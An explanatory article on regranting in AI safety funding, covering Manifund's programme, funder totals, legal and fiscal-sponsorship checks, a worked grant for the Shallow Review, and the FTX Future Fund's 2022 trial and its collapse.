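# Regranting: how donors delegate grant decisions to individual experts in AI safety

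## What is regranting, and what is it for?

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each decide what to fund. The method is used mainly in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Most regrantors have another job in the field and make grants on the side. The FTX Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial with over 100 regrantors. Manifund, a small American charity, has run a public programme every year since 2023.

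Regranting involves four parties, as an invented example shows. The donor is an engineer who wants to give $300,000 to AI safety but has no time to learn who does good work. She sends the money to the operator, a charity that runs a regranting programme, which splits it into three budgets of $100,000. One budget goes to a regrantor, a researcher whose job is testing AI models. At a workshop he meets a physics graduate who has a sound idea for catching models that cheat on tests, but no income after June. He recommends a grant of $18,000, enough for three months of rent and computing, and writes a paragraph explaining why. The operator checks that the grant is legal and pays the graduate, the grantee. The engineer learns about the grant when she reads the write-up.

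Manifund described regranting in similar terms when it launched its programme, and added that regrantors should decide according to the original donor's objectives. In practice, regrantors have a lot of discretion. The rules on Manifund's site don't restrict grants to a particular cause, and although the staff can veto any grant, they promise to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement".

Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events and could donate their winnings through its charitable arm. Early in 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Manifold to build an impact market, in which early backers of a charitable project hold impact equity, a notional share in whatever good the project later does. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, brought in the programmer Rachel Weinberg to build the site, which became Manifund. After the first funding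 round, they had to wait months before anyone could judge the projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested that they revive its regranting model and introduced them to a donor. An anonymous gift of $1.5 million covered most of the first regranting round.

### An older meaning of the word

Foundations used the word "regranting" long before this, with a different meaning. In ordinary philanthropy, a regranter is an organisation that receives a lump sum from a foundation and whose staff pass it on in smaller grants. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's *Using Intermediaries for Impact* describes how two other Chicago funders passed MacArthur money on to the city's small and mid-sized arts groups for more than 20 years. 360Giving's *Guide to regranting*, part of a British standard for publishing grant data, lists seven codes for money intended for onward distribution,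 all of which assume that the recipient is an organisation rather than an individual.

Szanton (2003), in *Toward More Effective Use of Intermediaries*, linked the spread of the practice to the rapid growth of foundation wealth in the 1980s and 1990s, and to newer foundations that hired few staff and made only large grants. The study drew on interviews with 70 funders, intermediaries and grantees. Intermediaries let funders act faster and get help from experts they could not have employed. But Szanton warned that an intermediary can acquire an interest in its grantees' success and start to exaggerate it, and so recommended independent evaluation. The warning also applies to AI safety, where most evidence about regranting comes from the organisations that run it.

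Both meanings were in use in February 2022. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced $150 million in extra money for one to five outstanding programmes at other foundations (Berger, Oehlsen and Smith, 2022, *Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge*). The largest award was $65 million to a global health team at the Gates Foundation (Smith, Oehlsen and Berger, 2023, *Announcing the Awardees for Our $150M Regranting Challenge*). That same February, Open Philanthropy recommended $7.8 million for "re-granting" by two funds (Good Ventures, *Effective Altruism Funds*). One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, had its managers score proposals and vote. The FTX Future Fund offered "discretionary budgets to independent part-time grantmakers" (*The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). Only the Future Fund let individuals decide on grants, and people in AI safety now usually mean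 its version when they talk about regranting.

Under regranting, donors still give their money to an organisation, which pays the grantees, but individual experts now decide who receives grants.

### How much money the field has

Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, counts 232 public grants from Coefficient in 2025, totaling $409 million, or about $1.8 million per grant. Individual grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, and the largest went to an AI safety nonprofit called Resolution in 2026. The true totals are higher because the public list is incomplete and lacks the Resolution grant. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, gave an expected total of around $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main funding partner alone.

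| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit funder | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | British nonprofit pooling money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
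| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds paid for by Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform on which several funders share evaluators | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M |
| Manifund | All programmes, including regranting | $6M | $8M |

Many of these figures are Manifund's estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to and through one another. Adding four smaller funders brings the total on the bulletin's list to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The growth is recent. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and $351 million in 2025.

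Regrantors account for only part of Manifund's line, because other donors and funds also pay projects through the site. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 146 grants in that cycle, an average of about $14,000 each. Manifund's regrantors gave about half a cent for every dollar that Coefficient gave in 2025. The Resolution grant alone is about 31 times the $5.1 million that they have given since 2023. At this size, regranting can matter only if it reaches people and projects that the large funders miss.

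### Why a large funder misses small projects

In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) asked how a few decision-makers can find many grants that they understand well enough to feel good about. Karnofsky, then one of the two people who approved Open Philanthropy's grants, described three approaches. Decision-makers can judge each project themselves after staff find it, set criteria and have reviewers score proposals, or choose people they trust and defer to them. Karnofsky favoured trusting people for high-risk giving, because a donor usually knows less about a field than the staff, who know less than the people doing the work. This approach depends on choosing the right people, which Karnofsky considered very hard.

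A regranting programme defers to its regrantors on nearly all grants, while Open Philanthropy deferred to its programme officers much less. Under a rule it was trying out, its decision-makers wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of an officer's grants, and would defer entirely on only a tenth.

Grantmakers are short of time as well as knowledge. Somebody has to read the proposal, talk to the applicant and write a recommendation whether the grant is $10,000 or $1 million. The larger grant presumably gets more scrutiny, but hardly a hundred times more. Coefficient Giving told job applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, $30 million is $15,000 an hour. At that rate, a grantmaker who spends an eight-hour day checking a $10,000 grant would otherwise have directed $120,000 in the same time. This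 gives large funders a reason to pass over small grants, and according to Manifund (2025), Longview rarely considers any under $200,000.

Scott Alexander, replying to the Coefficient post, doubted that grantmakers' time is so scarce. Alexander claimed to be able to name five organisations on the spot that could put another $10 million to good use, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders (Alexander has sometimes been one) allocate millions after a month or two of work. Luke Muehlhauser, the post's author, answered that some organisations want money from other sources, that extra spending at others would fall below Coefficient's bar for funding, and that others are waiting because nobody has had time to look at them.

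Alexander has a point that giving more to well-known organisations that seem good and short of money is quick and works tolerably well. But it does nothing for a graduate whom no funder has met. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of projects seeking money, likewise described the shortage of grantmakers as worst for smaller opportunities. Both posts were promotional, since Coefficient was hiring and grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, was looking for funders. Coefficient also closed an open request for proposals so that its staff could spend their time recruiting founders for new projects, which is stronger evidence of the shortage.

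Regranting is supposed to get around both limits by using what people in the field already know. The Future Fund called this local knowledge and asked its regrantors to look for easy chances to support people in their own networks. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, made a grant of this kind in October 2023. He knew that Rob Long, a leading researcher on whether AI systems could be conscious, had experiments ready to run and was unsure whether even to ask the AI companies for a desk and access to their models. A funder who didn't know Long would have had no proposal to read. Becker paid $7,200, less than a twenty-fifth of Longview's usual minimum, for five weeks of Long's time, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs.

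Grantmakers use the venture capital term "dealflow" for the supply of fundable projects that reaches them. Some of a regrantor's dealflow comes from colleagues and friends, and some from strangers who post proposals on Manifund's site. Neuronpedia, now a widely used tool for studying the inner workings of language models, began there as a request for $2,500, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. Even a good network doesn't guarantee a steady supply. A few weeks after handing out its first budgets in 2023, Manifund admitted that its regrantors were making grants more slowly than it had expected, and hoped that publicity would bring them more applications.

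Manifund's case for part-time grantmakers is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. It reasons that almost anyone with a specialism has noticed a few excellent opportunities, while a full-time grantmaker has already funded the obvious ones. This is hard to reconcile with full-time grantmakers' shortage of time. If good proposals are waiting in Coefficient's queue, the last $100,000 its staff give away still goes to something good, and a regrantor may not beat it. Regrantors would still be useful for reading proposals that would otherwise go unread, and this more modest claim has better evidence.

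Even that depends on the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose a regrantor gives $20,000 to a project that Coefficient would have funded a month later. The project gets its money a month sooner, and Coefficient saves $20,000, which is worth little to a funder with more money than time. Manifund therefore discourages its regrantors from funding organisations that have already raised $1 million or more, and it mostly avoids inviting people who already make grants elsewhere. For example, it would rather Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who mentors researchers in the MATS training programme, fund those researchers than fund MATS itself.

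Small early grants often come to nothing, and regranting's supporters accept this under the name of hits-based giving: a funder tolerates many failures because a few large successes should outweigh them. Open Philanthropy made the argument in 2016, saying that it would support work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates it with two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, their expected values are equal, and a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. (Coefficient adds that its estimates probably err on the optimistic side, which is a reason to lean towards the safer grant in practice.)

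Manifund argues that regrantors are well placed to bet on unusual projects because they decide alone, without a committee that might talk them out of it. Coefficient also believes that consensus filters out unusual projects, and it lets experienced staff approve some grants quickly. One went from proposal to approval in three days. Foundations can therefore make these bets too, but regranting lets more people make them, with smaller sums.

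It also makes regrantors who make risky grants hard to judge. The average Manifund regrantor made ten or eleven grants in the 2025 cycle. If each grant had an independent one-in-ten chance of a big success, about a third of regrantors would have no big success that year (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), even if their judgement was good.

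## How does a grant move from donor to project at Manifund?

A Manifund donor pays Manifold for Charity, the registered American charity behind the site, which holds the money until its staff send it to a project. The regrantor never receives it, and both the donor and the regrantor can only recommend what the charity should do with it.

### Setting the budgets

Donors can give to the programme as a whole and let Manifund divide the money, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or suggest a new regrantor. Manifund asks them to contribute another 5 percent on top of their donation towards its running costs. Even if every donor had paid this on the $2.1 million of budgets in the 2025 cycle, it would have raised only $105,000 for handling 146 grants, or about $720 per grant.

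Starting budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000 in 2023, and in 2025 Manifund advertised $100,000 or more per regrantor. Each budget appears as a balance on the regrantor's public profile. In mid-2025, for example, Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb, had $85,000 left to give and had offered another $4,500 to a project that was still pending. Leech's cash balance was $0. Anyone can add to a regrantor's budget, but the regrantor can't withdraw it.

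Any money a regrantor doesn't spend therefore stays with the charity, or it can go to another regrantor. During the first round, Austin Chen expected that Rachel Weinberg might pass on part of her budget this way. Manifund planned to end that round when the initial pool ran out or after six months, whichever came first. Little money has been left over since. According to Manifund's dashboard, regrantors gave away $2.0 million of their $2.1 million over the five quarters of the 2025 cycle.

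### From proposal to payment

Most applicants start by posting a public proposal that describes the project, the team and the ways the work might fail. It also sets two funding goals: the minimum that would make the project worth starting, and the full amount the applicant could use. Alternatively, a regrantor finds a potential grantee first and writes the proposal for them. Under Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, ordinary donors can only back proposals already on the site.

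A regrantor who likes a proposal pledges part of their budget to it, and other regrantors and members of the public can add to the pledge. Manifund takes the money only if the project reaches its minimum funding and the staff approve it. Otherwise the pledges go back to the people who made them.

Manifund also expects regrantors to explain their grants in public, but the explanations vary in detail. When Leech gave $10,000 to a philosopher who wanted to train AI systems in something like virtue, he wrote that the usual funders had turned the project down, that he had worked with the applicant before, and that he worried few people would read the results. He wrote seven words about a $500 grant to an experiment on reducing the need for sleep. Other regrantors seem to write nothing. Manifund's dashboard shows 25 regrantor contributions to the eight projects that received the most in the 2025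 cycle, and six of those contributions, including one of $30,000, have no comment.

The explanations are useful to other funders. In 2023 Evan Hubinger backed the founders of Timaeus, then a new research group, and Manifund credits his endorsement with bringing in money from two more regrantors. But publicity has a drawback for applicants. A commenter on the 2023 launch pointed out that a search for an applicant's name is more likely to turn up a public request for money if the name is rare. Manifund sends sensitive requests to other funders, but it has made an exception at least once, for a $200,000 grant to the research group Epoch AI. The proposal disclosed very little, which Richardson complained about in *What makes a good "regrant"?* on Manifund's own blog.

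Next, the grantee signs a contract. Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, in a July 2026 copy, states that the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant" and has only received a recommendation. The grantee promises to spend the money on the project described, ask before changing the project substantially, return unspent money and keep out of election campaigns. Almost all grantees also promise not to lobby for legislation. If the charity asks, the grantee must report every six months and again at the end.

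The charity can demand some or all of the money back from a grantee who misspends it, gives misleading information or stops work. If a grantee simply makes poor progress, the charity can recover only what remains unspent. This suits a programme in which many grants are expected to fail, because a researcher whose idea doesn't work out won't end up in debt.

The staff review the grant after the grantee signs, and if they approve it, they pay by bank transfer. Manifund says the money can arrive less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation "when needed". At the launch in 2023, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. The first figure is a best case and the second was a forecast, so applicants can't infer from them how long a typical grant takes. The one-week figure also excludes the time a proposal waits for a regrantor to take an interest.

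### What the charity has to check

When the staff review a grant, they check whether it is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. They leave it to the regrantor to judge whether the idea is good and whether the applicant can carry it out. But Manifund looks harder at grants that regrantors make to their own projects, and it investigates companies before funding them.

The staff would have to do this review even if they trusted every regrantor completely. Under American tax law, a donor can deduct a gift to a registered charity but not a gift to a private person. If a charity passed donations to whomever its donors named, donors could deduct gifts to their friends. A charity that pays outside projects must therefore be free to refuse them money. Panorama Global's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship?* warns against treating such a charity as a conduit for donations, because the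 charity keeps full legal control of the money and full responsibility for it. The D.C. Bar, the lawyers' association in Washington, advises the charity to release money only after confirming that the project will spend it permissibly.

Foreign grantees need extra care. *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, a staff member's undated working notes from when Manifold for Charity was new, collects warnings that a charity can lose its tax exemption by sending money to individuals abroad without proof of a charitable purpose. The staff member concluded that someone had to write down a grant's public benefit as well as consider it before approval. The 2026 agreement form has a space for this.

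In the same notes, the writer called the charity's bookkeeping "pretty loose". The charity pooled all its money, and staff tracked who had what in a table. The writer thought this was normal for a start-up but not good enough for an organisation that handles legal compliance for others. Manifund now does such work. In its *Find funding fast*, Chen reported that Manifund was helping a separate $1 million grant round with its legal arrangements and payments. A donor sending Manifund a large sum might reasonably ask how its bookkeeping has changed since the notes were written.

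### Paying people who aren't charities

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and pays out donations for people or projects without charitable status. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), working under an existing charity allows a project to receive tax-deductible grants. Individuals and informal groups can also have sponsors, according to *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from the New York public-interest law group NYLPI.

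This matters in regranting because many recipients are individuals. Manifund thinks many of the best regrants go to independent researchers, people changing careers, people travelling to conferences and organisations too new to have registered. Suppose the donor in the earlier example keeps her $300,000 in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she recommends gifts. Most such funds pay only registered charities. To receive $18,000 directly from her account, the physics graduate would first have to find a sponsor and sign an agreement with it. If the grant goes through Manifund, the donor-advised fund pays Manifold for Charity, which pays the graduate.

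Scott Alexander wrote that "sending money is terrible" after the first round of ACX Grants, the grant programme he runs through his blog. He had Manifund handle the payments for later rounds.

Manifund's relationship with its grantees is looser than some fiscal sponsorship. Panorama Global describes a sponsored project as operating as part of the sponsor's own charitable work. Manifund's grantees are not its employees or agents. They are responsible for their own work and indemnify the charity against claims arising from the project. They also pay any tax due on the grant, which a graduate with no income after June may not have budgeted for.

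### Investments, loans and purchases

A charity can also put money into companies. In 2023, Manifund looked into buying a stake in a start-up that hoped to end tooth decay. When a donor wants to support a company, Manifund now prefers investments and loans to grants, especially for $100,000 or more, because it thinks they encourage financial discipline.

Its main examples come from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF arranged a $400,000 investment in Equistamp, which supplies engineers for AI safety tests, and a $350,000 investment in Seldon, which backs AI security start-ups. Zhang also arranged a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch, a software research lab. Each amount is several times a typical regrantor's budget. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund has given $4.6 million to 46 projects through the site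 since 2024. The average of $100,000 per project is about seven times the average regrant in the 2025 cycle.

Equistamp was profitable but short of cash. It paid its engineers weekly, while most clients took 30 days to pay and the European Commission paid every six months. With $192,000 in the bank, it was turning work away. A commenter on Equistamp's *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure* called the request "a business loan disguised as a grant". Chris Canal, the chief executive, replied that the company would have much preferred a loan. The US government's small-business lender had turned the company down because his co-founder was British, and he said most private banks were following the same policy.

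Manifund used a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), in which the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money. This one had a cap of $8 million, so Manifund will get its shares as if the company were worth no more than that. At the cap, $400,000 buys about 5 percent of Equistamp. Manifund would get $2 million back if the company later sold for $40 million and the stake hadn't shrunk, and nothing if the company failed.

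Any proceeds go to AISTOF's balance on Manifund, where they can fund more grants. Manifund generally does the same for regrantors, returning repaid loans and profits to the account that the money came from. A regrantor who backs a profitable company therefore ends up with more to give away than one who backs equally valuable research that earns nothing.

Manifund also encourages purchase agreements, in which a funder promises to pay for a specific result. Its example is a $10,000 agreement for three long essays from the magazine *The New Critic*.

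### One grant from start to finish

In 2023 Leech and a collaborator summarised every live AI safety project they could find, including its staff, funding and results. They worked unpaid, and nobody would reimburse them afterwards. For the next edition, Leech (2024) asked for money in advance in *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*. The minimum was $8,000, for 80 hours of skimming everything and letting readers correct the mistakes. For $13,000 the team would check details much more carefully. The full goal of $17,000 would add a section on academic work and a "glossy formal report" for policymakers.

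Neel Nanda, a regrantor who works at Google DeepMind, paid the $8,000. He wasn't convinced much had changed since 2023, but he thought newcomers to the field needed a current list of what people were working on. He expected the cheap version to contain more errors, but he also expected commenters to find most of them. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who helps run MATS, gave another $1,000, according to Manifund's records.

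Chen then described the project in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) saw it. Putz told Leech that Open Philanthropy planned to recommend $5,000. Smaller donors gave too, until Leech asked people to stop because a private donor had offered to cover the rest.

| Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | $8,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | $1,000 |
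| Other donors through Manifund | $12,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $5,000 |
| Total | $26,000 |

The total is $9,000 more than the most expensive version would have cost. The $12,000 line is Richardson's figure and presumably includes a late $10,000 gift that Leech meant to spend partly on the 2025 edition. Without that gift, the total is $16,000, just under the full goal. Leaving it out also fits what Putz recalls, that the project had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy found it, since the two regrants and the smaller gifts come to $11,000.

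Coefficient Giving paid less than a fifth of the total, and other donors gave more than twice as much, though Manifund has since written that Nanda's grant and Chen's post led Coefficient "to fund the rest". Putz also mentioned that the review could have applied to one of Open Philanthropy's own calls for proposals. It might well have been funded without a regrantor, though probably later, but Putz did learn of it through Manifund.

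The team published *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) on 29 December, roughly on time. It lists research programmes with their aims, main people, recent papers, critics and known funding. The team spent about an hour on each. Leech wrote in his final report to the donors that all the spending was on salaries and that only one entry had needed notable corrections. A search of academic conferences found less than he had hoped. The proposal also included a goal of getting more than half of the people covered to sign off on the text, but the published review mentions only that the team asked "some reviewers" to comment on a draft.

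Leech dropped the glossy report after comments from funders, and Richardson adds that Open Philanthropy had decided not to pay for it. The review got about half as many upvotes as its predecessor on LessWrong, the forum where most of its readers are. Richardson would still have backed the grant knowing this, but reported that Nanda was less enthusiastic about how good it had been.

The surplus went towards *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), and the team spent about two hours on each entry instead of one. Under the 2026 agreement, a grantee would have to return leftover money unless Manifund approved a new use for it. Late in 2026 Leech, by then a regrantor, funded the next edition in full from his budget. He declared that he had run the earlier editions and that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money.

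## What did the FTX Future Fund's regranting trial find?

Manifund's programme is a smaller and more public version of one that the FTX Future Fund ran in 2022. The Fund was part of FTX's charitable arm, and most of its money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Its team hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in the first year, and mainly wanted to test ways of giving at that scale. They tried regranting alongside an open call, in which anyone could apply for funding. Their detailed results only cover the period up to mid-June 2022, five months before FTX went bankrupt.

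### How the trial worked

The FTX Future Fund announced the programme on 28 February 2022. It had already invited 21 regrantors, with typical budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. Others could apply by recommending a grant and filling in a short form. The Fund wanted people with good ideas that its own staff would probably miss, and it leaned towards people without easy access to money. By early April it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000. It had set aside over $100 million for them, and any budget unspent by the end of September would expire.

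More than 50 other people became grant recommenders. They had no budget but could suggest grants through a short form, and the staff gave their suggestions some deference. The Fund assigned people to the groups partly at random, because it wanted to try several versions of the programme and hoped that randomising would reduce quarrels over who got a budget.

Regrantors had to find their own ideas, deal with the grantees and answer for the quality of the work. The staff then looked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the surrounding community, usually decided within 72 hours, and paid the grantee. Regrantors could fund people they knew. When a prospective regrantor asked about this, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the programme, replied that a diverse network was part of what made a regrantor effective, but that regrantors had to disclose conflicts of interest.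 The staff were less willing to approve money for organisations that other funders in effective altruism already supported. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

One grant shows why the Fund cared about speed. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The staff approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down.

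The Fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the Fund later backed projects their grants had started. For example, a regrantor might give a student $20,000 to try out an idea, and the Fund might give the resulting project $400,000 a year later. The second grant would count in the regrantor's favour, even if nobody yet knew whether the project had done any good.

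Basing bonuses on the staff's judgment of grants is practical when results take years. But a regrantor who wanted the bonus would do best to fund the kinds of projects the staff already liked, and the Fund had recruited regrantors partly to cover the staff's blind spots. Paying for volume also encouraged regrantors to spend, as did the Fund's practice of topping up the budgets of those whose work it wanted to see more of. Neither the announcement nor the later update gives the rates of pay, so it's hard to tell how strong these incentives were.

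### What regrantors funded

By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The FTX Future Fund broke down both these and its grants as a whole by area.

| Area | Regrants | Value | All the Fund's grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 60 | $11M | 76 | $20M |
| Effective altruism | 41 | $7M | 61 | $34M |
| Epistemic institutions (such as forecasting) | 12 | $4M | 21 | $8M |
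| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 | $1M | 30 | $30M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 10 | $3M | 18 | $10M |
| Values and reflective processes | 7 | $1M | 13 | $3M |
| Economic growth | 5 | $5M | 9 | $7M |
| Four other areas | 22 | under $1M each | 34 | about $19M |

Regrantors made nearly four fifths of the Fund's AI grants and gave more than half of its AI money, but they gave only about a thirtieth of its biosecurity money. The Fund doesn't explain the difference, but the type of recipient is probably part of the reason. The biosecurity money included a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a vaccine company, which was more than any ordinary regrantor's budget. AI safety had many students and independent researchers who needed a few months' income. For example, regrantors made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to promising university students for summer study or research,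 mainly in AI safety.

The average regrant was about $185,000, thirteen times the average at Manifund in the 2025 cycle, but few grants were close to that size. Two thirds of them (110) were under $50,000, and these totaled about $2 million, or roughly $18,000 each. Another 11 grants, 7 percent of the total, were for $500,000 or more and added up to about $23 million, about three quarters of the money.

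The largest grant that the Fund named was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model. Ought received more than twice as much as the 110 smallest grants combined. Other regrantors gave $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, which employs forecasters, and invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, from which Manifund later grew. Most of the Future Fund's regrants seem to have reached individuals whom large funders overlook, as supporters of regranting often say it does, but most of the regranted money went to projects with budgets that a foundation would readily consider.

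### How regranting compared with the open call

The Fund's other grants came from the open call and from its own staff, who funded projects that they happened to know about.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | 49 | 6 |
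| $500,000 or more | 11 | 14 | 16 |

More than 1,700 people and organisations answered the open call, and the Fund accepted 4 percent of them. According to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), first reviewers thought that 43 percent of the applications had some chance of deserving money and that 20 percent deserved fairly close attention. The staff could quickly reject most of the rest, which had little to do with the Fund's aims, but they spent much of their time arguing about borderline cases. The whole exercise took about twice as long as they had hoped.

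The open call also brought in fewer new people than the Fund's team wanted. The team had imagined technology founders who had read about risks to humanity and would start something if the money was easy to get. Instead, most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the Fund's areas. They decided not to hold another open call for now, and wrote that regranting was the model they were "currently most excited about".

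The open call may have done badly because of how the Fund ran it. Applicants had three weeks, and a commenter on the update doubted that this was long enough for people outside effective altruism, many with full-time jobs, to come up with a fundable plan. Another commenter, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and was in touch with effective altruists, only heard of the Fund in mid-April, weeks after the call closed. The Fund had also promised to aim for decisions within 14 days, which left little time to read 1,700 applications. A call that stayed open all year might have attracted more outsiders and interrupted the staff less.

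Staff-led grants went about as the team expected. The staff thought these grants were good and took little time to make, but that the best would largely have been funded anyway. They also doubted they could make many more. The biggest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking, which the Fund described as another experiment with regranting, this time through an organisation.

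### How much the Fund's findings prove

The team reported that a majority of regrants went to opportunities they wouldn't have known about by default, and that these seemed about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. The first claim is believable, because the staff knew which projects they had already heard of. But it is based on the number of grants, not the amount of money, and 65 percent of the grants shared about 6 percent of the money, so the staff could have been unaware of every small project and familiar with every large one. They knew of Manifold Markets from elsewhere, since they list it among the interesting applicants to the open call.

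The claim about quality was a guess about how the projects would turn out, because the oldest regrants were three and a half months old and most regrantors had joined only in April. A student with a summer grant would barely have started. The team acknowledged that it was too early to judge the new projects and wrote that the founders looked impressive "based on their previous work". The team had also designed the programme it was assessing and approved its grants.

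Future Fund staff reported that about 80 percent of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without giving the regrantor special deference. That is reassuring if the worry is that regrantors spend carelessly, but it is a poor measure of the small grants because it counts dollars. The 11 largest grants made up about three quarters of the money, so the staff could have reached 80 percent by approving of those and a handful of others. The remaining 20 percent, about $6 million, is three times what all 110 small grants cost, so the staff could have reported the same figure even if they would have turned down every small grant.

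If the staff would have approved four fifths of the money anyway, the regrantors' main contribution to those grants was finding and assessing the projects. Deferring to regrantors may have changed the decision only on the other fifth. The outcomes of those grants would be the best evidence of whether regrantors saw things that the staff couldn't, but the Fund didn't say which grants they were.

The trial showed more firmly that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The two gave away similar sums, but regranting made 168 grants and the open call made 69, so regranting must have taken less than about a quarter as much staff time per grant. The team expected regranting to become more efficient, because much of the time had gone into setting up the programme.

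Dominik Peters, commenting on the update, asked about a related estimate that the Fund's other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. He wanted to know whether it included regrantors' time. In its comparisons, the update counts only the team's own time. If 50 active regrantors each spent 40 hours talking to people and reading proposals, they would have put in 2,000 hours in total, a full working year for one person. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the open call probably took more of applicants' time, which makes a fair comparison hard. Even if regranting takes just as many hours, its main benefit to a donor who can't hire enough staff may be that it finds extra people to do the work.

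More than half of the Fund's 100-plus regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while others had spent their whole budgets and received more. Perhaps 50 were active, and they averaged three or more grants each. An idle regrantor costs little, because the budget stays with the Fund. But the results describe only the people who were keen enough to act within the first few months, and an operator that recruits 100 experts shouldn't expect all of them to make grants.

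The Fund had randomly assigned some people to receive a budget and others only a recommendation form, so it could later have compared the projects that the two groups brought in. A large difference would have been good evidence about what a personal budget adds, but the update doesn't report results for grant recommenders separately. Parker Whitfill, another commenter, suggested comparing the groups and likened this to studies that use the random assignment of court cases to judges. The analogy is loose because judges don't find their own cases. Whitfill also proposed approving some grants at random and assessing both funded and rejected applicants a few years later.

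The team planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically after the trial. They were also working on a standard way to estimate how much good each grant did for its cost. Neither the review nor the estimates seem to have appeared. In mid-October 2022, a commenter on the original announcement asked whether the programme had finished, and nobody answered.

The final total is uncertain. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short item on a cryptocurrency news site, reports, citing the Fund, that regrantors had committed over $50 million and staff over $160 million by 1 September. Fortune (2022) gave $160 million as the Fund's total awards by the same date, probably leaving out the regrants. When Manifund launched its programme in 2023, it said the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million over six months.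 That looks like the sum the Fund set aside, of which regrantors had committed only around half by 1 September, with a month to go.

### What the collapse did to grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

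Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The Fund had awarded him $158,000 for fees and living costs but hadn't yet paid. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, and he left on 1 February. Howcroft (2023) reported his case for Reuters in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, and counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each.

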